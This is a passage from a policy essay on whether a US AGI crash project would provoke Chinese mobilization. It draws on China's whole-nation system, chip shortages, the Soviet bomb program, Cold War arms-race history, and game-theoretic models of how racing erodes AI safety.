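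Mei did not think the United States was close to superintelligence, since today's models are still clearly short of it. Mei explained the name largely by domestic politics. In Mei's reading, the administration wanted to separate the industry it was promoting from fears about more advanced systems, so that those fears would not slow data centers and investment. Companies went along because they hoped for lighter regulation and government support.

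Mei took the Super Intelligence Force more seriously as a change in how the government works. American departments usually keep their own responsibilities while the White House coordinates them. The Force seemed closer to a Chinese leading group, in which senior officials choose a national task and bring together the departments they need. Mei already treated a coordinating committee as a sign of strategic mobilization, and a project with a budget and a mandate to build superintelligence would give writers like Mei far more evidence of it.

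None of this proves what Xi Jinping and his advisers think in private. Fearon's reasoning about signals applies to Chinese statements as well as American ones. If the foreign ministry would be equally likely to say that it "respects" the new name whether its leaders were alarmed or amused, the statement is not evidence of either. Mei's commentary shows that censors let an alarmed reading reach Chinese readers, but the commentary may have no influence on policy.

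China's spending and cyber operations would be more informative. Large orders for decoys and quieter submarines, or repeated attempts to break into the power systems of American data centers, would suggest that Beijing feared that AI could disarm it. Even these signs would need careful interpretation. China's recent nuclear buildup began before the Commission proposed an AGI project, so it does not by itself show how Beijing would respond to one.

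## Would China answer with a national mobilization?

Critics expect China to respond to an American project with a national effort of its own, and China has an established way to organize one. In the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), the Communist Party picks a strategic goal and concentrates state, military, academic and company resources on it. Chinese leaders used this system to build nuclear weapons and satellites and are now using it to make better computer chips, but they have not yet used it to build AGI.

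### How the whole-nation system works

The Party's top leaders set the goals. For civilian technology, they work through the Central Science and Technology Commission, which they created in 2023. Its head, Ding Xuexiang, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, and was Xi Jinping's chief of staff for ten years. Cheung (2025) explains in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* that the commission sets strategy, chooses major research projects and deploys the national laboratories. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles its daily work, and Xi has the final say. Naughton and colleagues (2023) interpreted the 2023 change as Xi imposing central direction after several years of bottom-up experiments.

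Ministries then hand out the work. Johnson's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* lists the main recipients as state-owned companies, elite universities, national laboratories, military research institutes and technology companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Local governments, state policy banks and venture capital funds also contribute. The participants often form an "innovation consortium." Cheung counts 24 of these at the national level, including one for carbon fiber and another for core electronic components. For the most strategic tasks, central agencies set up the consortium and put a state-owned company in charge, with universities and private companies as members.

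Under Mao Zedong, the state usually gave a job to a single research organization and supplied everything it needed. The Party's Central Committee called for a "new-type" system in October 2019, as American restrictions began to cut Chinese companies off from foreign technology. A commission chaired by Xi adopted more detailed guidelines in September 2022, although Asia Times noted that the full text was not public.

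The new version brings in competition and private money. For the Chang'e 4 mission, which landed on the far side of the moon in 2019, the organizers accepted research bids from institutions outside the space industry. The current *15th Five Year Plan*, in Euclera's translation, adds prizes, state subsidies paid after a team delivers, and "race-track" selection, in which several teams work on the same problem. China's leaders could therefore mobilize AI companies without nationalizing them or choosing one winner at the start.

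### Three earlier responses to the United States

China began its strategic weapons programs out of fear of an American attack. The United States had hinted at using nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War and again in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954 and 1955. Mao's government decided to build a bomb in January 1955. The Soviet Union helped at first, then withdrew its support in 1959 and 1960. In 1962 the Party put a Central Special Commission of senior leaders in charge of the whole effort.

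China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, a missile with a live nuclear warhead in October 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. It launched its first satellite in April 1970. China was very poor then, so its leaders funded only a few projects. Cheung adds that the system was better at inventing weapons than at producing them, and output stayed low.

The 863 Program had a less direct cause. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from missiles, partly with weapons in space. In 1985 European countries started Eureka, a joint program in civilian high technology. Four senior Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping in March 1986 to warn that China would fall behind, and Deng approved a response within days. The program took its name from the year and month of the letter and covered fields such as lasers, space, computing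 and biotechnology. But Deng was cutting strategic research to focus on economic growth, and Cheung writes that high-level programs of this kind had "shoestring budgets."

The United States provoked a much stronger response in May 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called the bombing a mistake. China's leaders decided that their country was in grave danger and started the 995 Program, which they oversaw directly. The program led to anti-ship ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters.

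American actions helped cause all three programs, which supports the critics. But the programs differed enormously in size, and a list of Chinese responses leaves out the American projects that China ignored. For example, China did not try to race Apollo to the moon, and only began its lunar program in 2004. It seems to have mobilized hardest when its leaders feared for the country's safety.

Chinese leaders who thought an ASI project could disarm them would see it as more like the threats of the 1950s than like Apollo. Xi also gives security a much higher priority than Deng did. According to Cheung, Chinese planners now assume that rivalry with the United States is becoming militarized and that China is permanently losing access to Western technology. A large response is therefore more likely now than it was in 1986.

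### Why the system has struggled with chips

Political will and money have not been enough to make China a leader in advanced chips. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and added new rounds in 2019 and 2024, with a combined capital of almost 690 billion yuan, or about $95 billion. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Engineering compared 26 Chinese industries with their foreign competitors and ranked chips among the five furthest behind. A 2023 assessment forecast that chips would still lag in 2030, but that robots and civilian aircraft would be among the world's best by then.

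China is far behind the United States in AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and predicted that they would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

The bottleneck has also moved from processors to memory as China has worked on it. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, would soon have enough capacity to no longer limit Huawei's output. It estimated that SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. But AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could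 stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI.

A bomb program succeeds if a few devices work, whatever they cost, but a chip industry has to make millions of nearly perfect devices using machines and materials from hundreds of suppliers. One weak supplier can hold up all the others. *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (2024) describes another problem, a gap between Chinese research institutions and industry that makes it hard to turn scientific results into technology. The state has had much more success at directing industrial development.

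The effort has had some success. In 2018 a Chinese newspaper listed 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, and in 2023 Chinese media counted only 14 left. But progress has been slow, and an AGI project would need both to train one very capable model, which is a bit like building the first bomb, and to mass-produce the chips to train and run it.

### How China organizes AI in 2026

Private companies build China's leading models. Moonshot AI, for example, developed Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download. The state claims some of the credit. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team."

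Officials influence the companies without running their research. afraw's *Mandate of AI* recounts how Chinese regulators blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents. USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026) reported that Beijing had pressed developers to use domestic hardware but had not put the same pressure on their training methods. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably let its best labs use whatever chips worked and instead take a close interest in how they trained their models.

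AI has appeared in China's five-year plans since 2016. In the plan for 2026 to 2030, Beijing promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies. The promise applies to chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models appear in a later passage on frontier research, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), however, reported the promise as a pledge to support AI and quantum technology, among others.

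The planners want to explore paths to general AI. They also want a "brain-inspired general intelligence system," which they list under brain science, between new treatments for brain disease and work on infectious diseases. They set no budget or deadline for either aim.

The plans for computing power are large but similarly undirected. Officials want to join the country's data centers into one network and schedule work across it. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes this as a decades-long project meant to make computing as easy to use as electric light. The five-year plan leaves the construction and operation of data centers largely to the market. It calls only for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters, which an AGI project would need most.

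The state also invests directly. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and the plan calls for more venture capital from a separate national fund. Provinces add their own money and political support, mostly to get AI into industry under the AI Plus policy. On October 8, 2026, the Party secretary of Guangdong visited Tencent and met its chief AI scientist, Shunyu Yao, who used to work at OpenAI. They want to put Tencent's models into the province's factories, according to ChinaTechNews' *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI* (2026).

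### What a crash program would add

China's leaders could quickly find more money. If they spent the same share of national output as the US spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak, they would spend nearly $80 billion a year, about ten times the size of the national AI fund. But they could not spend it all on Chinese AI chips, because the factories could not make enough. Even if Huawei doubled its 2026 output, it would produce less than 8% as much computing power as Nvidia.

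New orders would also take time to fill. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at Taiwan's TSMC. SMIC also gets far fewer working chips from each wafer.

A crash program could more easily concentrate the chips that China already has. Suppose five Chinese labs each have computing power equal to 200,000 Nvidia chips, and the leading American lab has two million. If Beijing merged the five, the new lab would have the equivalent of one million chips, and the American lab's advantage would fall from tenfold to twofold without any new production.

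In practice the gain would be smaller. The labs own different kinds of chips in different cities, so engineers cannot easily combine them for one training run. Companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, so a crash program would take computing power away from the factories and hospitals that AI Plus is supposed to equip. Researchers who now compete might share their best methods, but they could end up working under a state-owned company with little experience of frontier AI.

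In the earlier example of a 12-month American lead, a Chinese speedup of only about 29% was enough to cancel what a US project gained. China might achieve that by merging its labs, especially if its spies also stole American methods.

The chip shortage matters most in the next few years. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but expects Huawei's chips to still be three to four years behind Nvidia's then. If AGI arrives in 2028, a Chinese crash program would have to rely mainly on existing chips, imports and theft. If it arrives in 2036, China would have had a decade to build factories, so an American project that provoked a crash program in 2027 would have done much more to intensify the race.

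### What people in China have told visitors

The most direct evidence that an American project would set off a Chinese one comes from Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who published notes from a two-week visit to China in late 2024 as *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" could backfire*. He found considerable technical competence but little funding or political will for AGI. Most people he asked did not know what might change that. One suggestion was that a prominent AI project led by the US government would change it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance.

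Todd concluded that calls for such a project could easily backfire. To keep its lead, the United States would do better to stay quiet and hope that China's attitude lasted. If it went ahead anyway, it would need much stricter export controls. This fits the evidence on chips, because a provoked China would be least able to catch up if it could not buy the hardware.

But this is one suggestion from one trip, and most of the people he asked had no answer. Other visitors have come back with different impressions. Steve Hsu, an American physicist who met investors and technologists in Beijing in 2024, described "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind in the race to AGI. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes him as saying that national plans to build data centers and make the necessary chips were already in place. If so, there would be less new mobilization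 for an American project to trigger.

In the spring of 2026, afraw visited almost every major Chinese lab and found that the staff, unlike many people in Silicon Valley, did not seem to think of themselves as responsible for humanity's fate. This suggests there is little demand for a crash program among the engineers who would have to carry it out, though a letter from four scientists was enough to start one in 1986.

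These accounts are very few and all informal. They mostly record what investors, scientists and engineers think, while a handful of Party leaders would make the decision in private. They make Todd's warning plausible but cannot show how likely a Chinese mobilization would be.

### Reasons to expect a different response

China might respond by spreading AI through its economy even faster. Huang Zhuo and Zhou Ding argue in a 2026 commentary on AI Plus that global competition has already moved from model performance to whole industrial ecosystems. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy. Chinese leaders who saw the competition this way might welcome an American crash program as an expensive distraction and put their own money into robots, power plants and cheap models for export.

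Confidence could also make China's leaders less likely to panic. In July 2026 Zhang Shuangxi, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences, told the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, that China was level with the world's leaders in AI and ahead in some areas. A government that believed this would feel less need to risk a crash program, though an American breakthrough could quickly change its mind.

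Other skeptics think China could do little more even if it wanted to. According to a summary of an episode of the technology podcast Your Undivided Attention, American export controls significantly limit China's ability to run a project like the Manhattan Project. This is persuasive about chipmaking, where China is already spending heavily and using unconventional measures, but less so about AI development as a whole, because Beijing has not merged the labs, taken over their computing power or given them a deadline. An American project would therefore be more likely to change how China used its chips than how many it could make.

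### Signs that a mobilization had begun

Several changes would suggest that Beijing had moved from supporting AI companies to running a crash program:

1. Party leaders put a senior figure in charge of general AI, with a deadline, as they did for the weapons programs in 1962.
2. Officials order Alibaba, Tencent and other companies to hand over computing power, and cloud customers face sudden shortages or higher prices.
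3. The state starts building an ultra-large AI cluster instead of studying whether to build one.
4. Beijing stops pressing labs to use domestic hardware and helps them to get every foreign chip they can.
5. Leading researchers from rival companies move to one site, stop publishing and rarely travel abroad.
6. Chinese labs stop releasing their best models for anyone to download.

The movement of chips and electricity would be the best evidence of a mobilization, because it is expensive and hard to hide. A new committee would be easier to miss. For example, the Central Science and Technology Commission held its first meeting without announcing it, and by mid-2024 only one of the major projects it had approved was public.

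Some of these changes also have innocent explanations. A company might stop releasing its models because it wants to charge for them, and Beijing might restrict researchers' travel to stop foreign companies from hiring them. American officials who already had a national project to defend might still treat either change as proof of a Chinese crash program and speed up their own project, even though China had not begun to mobilize.

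## What the Soviet atomic bomb program shows about action and reaction

The Soviet atomic bomb program is probably the best-documented case of a state answering an American crash program with one of its own. Stalin's spies told him about the Manhattan Project years before the United States bombed Hiroshima, but he did not launch an all-out effort until two weeks after the bombing. The case helps distinguish a rival's response to news of a project from its response to proof that the project has worked.

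### What Stalin knew before Hiroshima

The historian David Holloway told the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), using newly opened archives and interviews with the physicists. Russia has since published many more documents. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, he says these would change some details but not the basic story.

Soviet physicists were studying chain reactions before the Manhattan Project began, and by 1941 two of them had calculated that a bomb might need only ten kilograms of nuclear material. The German invasion that June stopped most Soviet work on the subject. That autumn, a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret report in which British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible.

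Moscow did nothing with the report. German troops were closing in on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, quotes a KGB officer who said Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily "on work which had no future."

In September 1942, after hearing that Germany was working on a bomb too, Stalin ordered the Academy of Sciences to find out whether one was possible. The academy founded Laboratory No. 2 the following April under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists his starting resources, which included 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments. In 1944 the laboratory had a staff of 100, including support workers.

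Kurchatov knew how far behind he was because Soviet intelligence showed him stolen papers. In September 1944 he went through 3,000 new pages. In a letter to Beria that month, Kurchatov (1944) described an unprecedented concentration of scientific and engineering power abroad and called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory." Beria took charge in December and the work sped up, but the program remained small. Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people were involved in early 1945. That May, after Germany's surrender, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for the laboratory.

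### The crash program

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Harry Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet officials who were there later wrote that Stalin responded privately that the Soviet program would have to speed up. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

On August 20, Stalin signed an edict of the State Defense Committee (1945) that created a Special Committee of nine men to supervise all atomic work. Beria chaired it, and only two members were scientists. The committee had its own account at the state bank, and no outside organization could demand information about the program without special permission. The edict also put Beria in charge of all spying on foreign atomic bombs.

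Stalin summoned Kurchatov to the Kremlin in January 1946, soon after the Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. According to Kurchatov's (1946) notes on the meeting, Stalin wanted him to work "on a Russian scale," quickly and crudely, without looking for cheap methods. Stalin also promised that several thousand scientists could live very well, with country houses and cars.

By 1951 the program involved more than 600,000 people. About half prospected for or mined uranium, including 200,000 in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany. More than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made bomb material. Many of the builders were prisoners, as Holloway (2004) notes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

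To save time, the Soviet physicists copied an American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for them at Los Alamos, had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July 1945. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) made a Soviet version of that bomb the first goal. Kurchatov had promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947, but problems with plutonium production helped delay the test until August 29, 1949. American officials were still shocked that the program had succeeded so soon.

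Estimates differ on how much time the spies saved. Kovalchuk and colleagues put it at about a year, but they work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory and may want to credit its scientists. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which suggests the spies saved two or three years.

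### What caused the acceleration

Soviet intelligence had followed British and then American work for almost four years, yet the Soviet effort was still only about the size of a large factory, so the existence of the American program does not explain the timing. The war against Germany accounts for much of the delay. But the request for only 400 people came after that war had ended, so a lack of resources is probably not the whole explanation. The end of the war in Europe is an imperfect test of this, because Stalin was still preparing to attack Japan.

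The bombing of Hiroshima fits the timing much better. Until then, Beria could doubt both that the Americans were serious and that an atomic bomb would work. If the memoirs about Potsdam are accurate, Stalin decided to hurry shortly before Hiroshima, but after the Americans had tested their bomb.

Stalin's wider aims explain why he wanted a bomb at all. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted one even if Truman had kept him fully informed, because he was worried about "the American monopoly of the bomb." Stalin also spent heavily on rockets, radar and jet engines, since he expected another great war in 20 or 30 years. Hiroshima seems to have determined when he started a crash program and how much he put into it. The United States might have delayed the Soviet bomb by several years if it had never used or tested one in public, but it probably could not have prevented it.

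Historians disagree about what Stalin feared. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that Soviet leaders expected their country to be the next target. Holloway thinks Stalin saw no immediate danger of war and was more afraid that the Americans would use the bomb to dictate the postwar settlement. Stalin knew from Fuchs that the Americans had only a few bombs. They had nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947. Holloway's view fits Stalin's later behavior better, because a leader who expected an atomic attack is unlikely to have blockaded Berlin in 1948.

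The Manhattan Project was secret, so the Soviet case cannot show how Stalin would have responded if Roosevelt had announced it in 1942. A law funding an AGI project would be stronger evidence of American intentions than the intelligence reports that Beria distrusted, but it would not prove that AGI was possible.

In an earlier example, seeing a funded project raised Chinese analysts' estimate that the United States was committed to building superintelligence from 50% to about 91%. Suppose they also think a committed country has only a 20% chance of success and an uncommitted one has none. Seeing the project would then raise their estimate of the chance that the United States builds superintelligence from 10% to about 18%. A convincing demonstration would raise it to nearly 100%.

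The Soviet case therefore gives only modest support to the claim that China would mobilize as soon as Congress funded a project, and much stronger support to the claim that it would mobilize after the project's first unmistakable success.

The Soviet case also gives little reason to think that openness would have avoided the race. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted to tell Stalin about the bomb before the United States used it, and to treat it as a common threat. Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his book but had changed his mind by the time he finished. He told the Nuclear Museum that speaking frankly to Stalin at Potsdam might have eased some of the later bitterness, but that Stalin might also have taken it as a threat.

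### McNamara's rule and Wohlstetter's objection

The Soviet test alarmed Washington in turn, although the Soviet Union had hardly any bombs yet. In September 1967, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara described such reactions as a general rule, saying that a nuclear buildup on either side, or even the realistic prospect of one, must "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014).

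McNamara used missile defense as his example. He argued that if the United States defended the whole country, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel out the advantage (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). The cause is partly caution. Elsewhere in the speech, McNamara (1967) said that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case." When both sides do this, each prepares for a larger force than the other intends to have, and the other then has to plan for that buildup.

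In December 1962 McNamara told President Kennedy that he would take the number of strategic weapons the country needed, "double it and buy it."

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the action-reaction idea a "portentous tautology" in 1974. The charge has some merit, because if any later Soviet weapon counts as a reaction to an earlier American one, no evidence could refute the idea. Wohlstetter also denied that mistakes about a rival had to produce larger budgets. American officials sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated Soviet forces. McNamara, for instance, reported in his *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson that the Soviet Union was deploying protected long-range missiles faster than intelligence agencies had forecast.

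Spending figures make the strict version of McNamara's rule hard to defend. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) cites a 1969 estimate that American spending on strategic forces had fallen to $8–9 billion a year, while Soviet spending had risen sharply to $16–18 billion. If American restraint reliably led the Soviets to show restraint, Soviet spending should have fallen too. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, described the pattern in 1979, saying, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

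These figures do not prove that the Soviet Union ignored the United States. Annual spending measures how fast a country is buying weapons, not how many it has. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers and 656 launchers on submarines, so it could cut annual spending and remain very strong. Missiles also take years to design and build, so the Soviet buildup of the late 1960s could have been a response to the American buildup of the early 1960s. Comparing the two budgets in the same year would miss such a response.

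Trachtenberg and colleagues work for an institute that favors modernizing American nuclear weapons, and many of the people they interviewed had helped run such programs. But they also quote a more balanced history, commissioned by the Pentagon and completed in 1981. It rejected the idea that either country built strategic forces only in direct and immediate response to the other, and found "complex patterns of mutual influence." A 1995 study for the Pentagon concluded that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons they built depended mainly on their defense industry's need for steady production.

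For AGI, this means that American restraint would not guarantee Chinese restraint, and that China might answer an American project late, respond with something quite different, or even negotiate. Trachtenberg and colleagues point out that after the United States put new missiles in Europe to counter Soviet SS-20s, the two countries agreed to eliminate that whole class of weapon. This is one of the better precedents for Aschenbrenner's hope that strength would bring China to the table. But both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, whereas Aschenbrenner would ask China to give up superintelligence while the United States kept it.

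### Races against rivals who were not running

A government can also react to a program that barely exists. Leo Szilárd, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, helped Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He had good reason to worry. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for use in reactors.

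But in June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a crash program, mainly because a bomb would come too late for the war and would use materials and workers needed elsewhere. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists were not serious. The whole German effort probably involved about 1,000 people. The US Army was setting up the Manhattan Project that summer.

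Reports of the German work also helped to persuade Stalin to restart Soviet research. The German program was weak, but it contributed to much stronger programs in the United States and the Soviet Union. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists carried on after learning that Germany had no bomb. Without the fear of Hitler, the United States might have built the bomb years later, perhaps in peacetime. Starting in 1942 was still reasonable, because Szilárd and his colleagues had no reliable way to learn how far German research had advanced, and underestimating it could have given Hitler a nuclear monopoly.

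The "missile gap" is a less excusable case. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November the Gaither Report, a secret report to President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. Some intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. At RAND, Daniel Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter such an attack, and did not join the generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

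In 1961 Ellsberg learned of a new estimate that the Soviet Union had four operational missiles. The United States had about 40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which had helped create the false belief that the Soviets were ahead. Ellsberg later wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that his fear "was based on illusion."

The American buildup continued after the correction. More than a year after the government learned the truth, McNamara advised Kennedy to double the requirement. A critic in The New York Review of Books later accused McNamara of giving in to Kennedy over the missile gap and wasting billions of dollars. A few years later, the Soviet Union began its own large buildup, and the two countries were then in the race that Americans had earlier imagined.

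An American AGI project could repeat this mistake if it began with an exaggerated account of Chinese progress. Chinese military researchers who tell newspapers that their country is ahead in AI may be as unreliable as Khrushchev was. But the United States can check more easily than Szilárd could, by watching where China's chips and electricity go. If it checked before committing itself and found no Chinese AGI project, it would have less reason to start a crash program.

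### What carries over to AGI

Theft probably matters more for AI than it did for the bomb. Even with Fuchs's description of the bomb, the Soviet Union needed reactors, uranium and hundreds of thousands of workers. A thief who copied a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it. To build the next model, the thief would also need good scientists, as Stalin did, and China has them.

**Prestige** also motivated the Soviet program and would matter in an AGI race. Kurchatov asked Beria for an effort worthy of "our Great State," and Holloway writes that Soviet scientists welcomed the chance to prove what they could do. A declared US project could provoke China partly through prestige, before the project had built anything. If Washington announced that it would lead the world in the most important technology ever invented, Chinese scientists might want to compete even if they doubted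 that the project would succeed.

Soviet fear of the American nuclear monopoly is the most important part of the precedent. American officials had no clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions, but Stalin expected threats and took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that they would not work. The United States gained little politically from its four-year monopoly, and the 1946 talks on international control failed. Chinese leaders would have even more reason to expect threats from an American AGI project whose supporters openly wanted dominance.

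AGI has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which is a distinct event that rivals can detect. An American aircraft detected the fallout from the Soviet test. AI improves gradually, so a government might panic over an impressive demonstration or overlook a more dangerous system that its rival kept secret.

Stalin could also safely wait for proof, because a few American bombs could not defeat the Soviet Union. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage within months, a rival that waited for a demonstration would act too late. Chinese leaders who believed this might mobilize much earlier than Stalin did.

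The Soviet solution to **scarce uranium** also does not apply well to China's shortage of advanced chips. In December 1945 Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The following year the Soviets found large deposits in their zone of Germany, and they eventually got all the uranium they needed by sending 300,000 people to prospect and mine. China cannot overcome its chip shortage with that kind of labor.

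## Deadlines and safety in state crash programs

Stalin told Kurchatov to build the Soviet bomb quickly and crudely. Critics expect an American AGI project to face a milder version of that order. They think a president would promise a result, keeping that promise would come to matter more than testing, and engineers would deploy a system before they had finished checking it. Advocates answer that a project would build a lead and use part of it to work on safety. Game theory and the records of earlier crash programs each give some support to both sides.

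### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal account of why racers cut safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

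The winner's safety level, *s*, is its chance of success. A winner with *s* = 0.7 has a 70% chance of a working AI and a 30% chance of a disaster that hits everyone. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

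Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team gains by changing only its own choice, for three states of knowledge. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and µ and *e* are both 1.

- **No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With *n* teams, each chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), which is 0.5 here. The stronger team wins and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.
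- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability and chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half its capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%.
- **Public information.** Everyone knows everything. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, which is 0.2 here, so the risk is 80%.

(If any of these formulas gives a number above 1, the team simply chooses complete safety.)

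The public case is the worst because the leader has to lower its own safety enough to keep the weaker team from gambling. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, its score would be 0.5. The weaker team could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, and at full enmity it would prefer a 10% chance of success to losing. At a safety level of 0.2, the leader scores 0.6, which the weaker team could only equal by taking no precautions.

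The example has one particular pair of teams. Averaged over all possible capabilities, with µ still at 1, the risk of disaster in a two-team race is:

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 50% |
| Private information | 56% | 67% |
| Public information | 42% | 67% |

Greater enmity raises the risk in every row, which supports the critics. Knowledge of rivals has a less consistent effect, since public information is safer than private at the lower level of enmity. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) made the game more realistic by letting the weaker side sometimes win through luck. They found that public information is then usually safer, because states that discover a wide gap compete less hard. The exception is a race in which a small lead almost guarantees victory, which is how many advocates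 of a project describe the race to superintelligence.

### What a merger would do to the risk

Having fewer teams usually reduces the danger, which supports the advocates' case. In the earlier example of four American labs and one Chinese lab, the risk of disaster is 67% with public information and enmity at 0.5. If the American labs merge, two teams remain and the risk falls to 42%.

But a merger into a declared national project could make the two remaining teams more hostile. If enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the risk would rise back to 67%, and the merger would have barely reduced it. If enmity had started below about 0.49 and risen to 1, the merged race would be more dangerous than the original. If the companies kept competing alongside the project, as the Commission's proposal would allow, there would be six teams and a risk of 72% even with no added enmity.

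These figures are calculated as if American labs were as hostile to one another as to China, which probably exaggerates the danger before the merger. They also leave out the benefit of pooling chips and researchers, which could lengthen the merged team's lead. With public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a project that doubled both would not change it. Nobody has measured either quantity, but that ratio fairly summarizes what the two sides disagree about.

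A merger can also raise risk even if enmity stays the same. When capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a high µ) and teams know only their own strength, the weak teams take the risks, and a merger makes a weak team more likely to win by leaving fewer competitors. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a related game in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and again find that more firms means more spending on speed. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, lists a government project among the policies that could help, because it could make private competitors more careful. This applies to a project "designed to prioritize safety rather than speed," whereas the Commission asked for one "dedicated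 to racing."

Better safety research would not necessarily end the race. In the two-firm game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), both firms can keep racing forever even if safety research advances almost as fast as they do. Great danger does not always make racers stop either. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that already face a severe risk race for longer because they have little left to lose. Officials who believed that China was about to build an uncontrollable system anyway might reason the same way.

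All of this assumes that people facing a rival trade safety for speed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could take one safe step or one and a half unsafe steps, and unsafe steps raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. They had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference.

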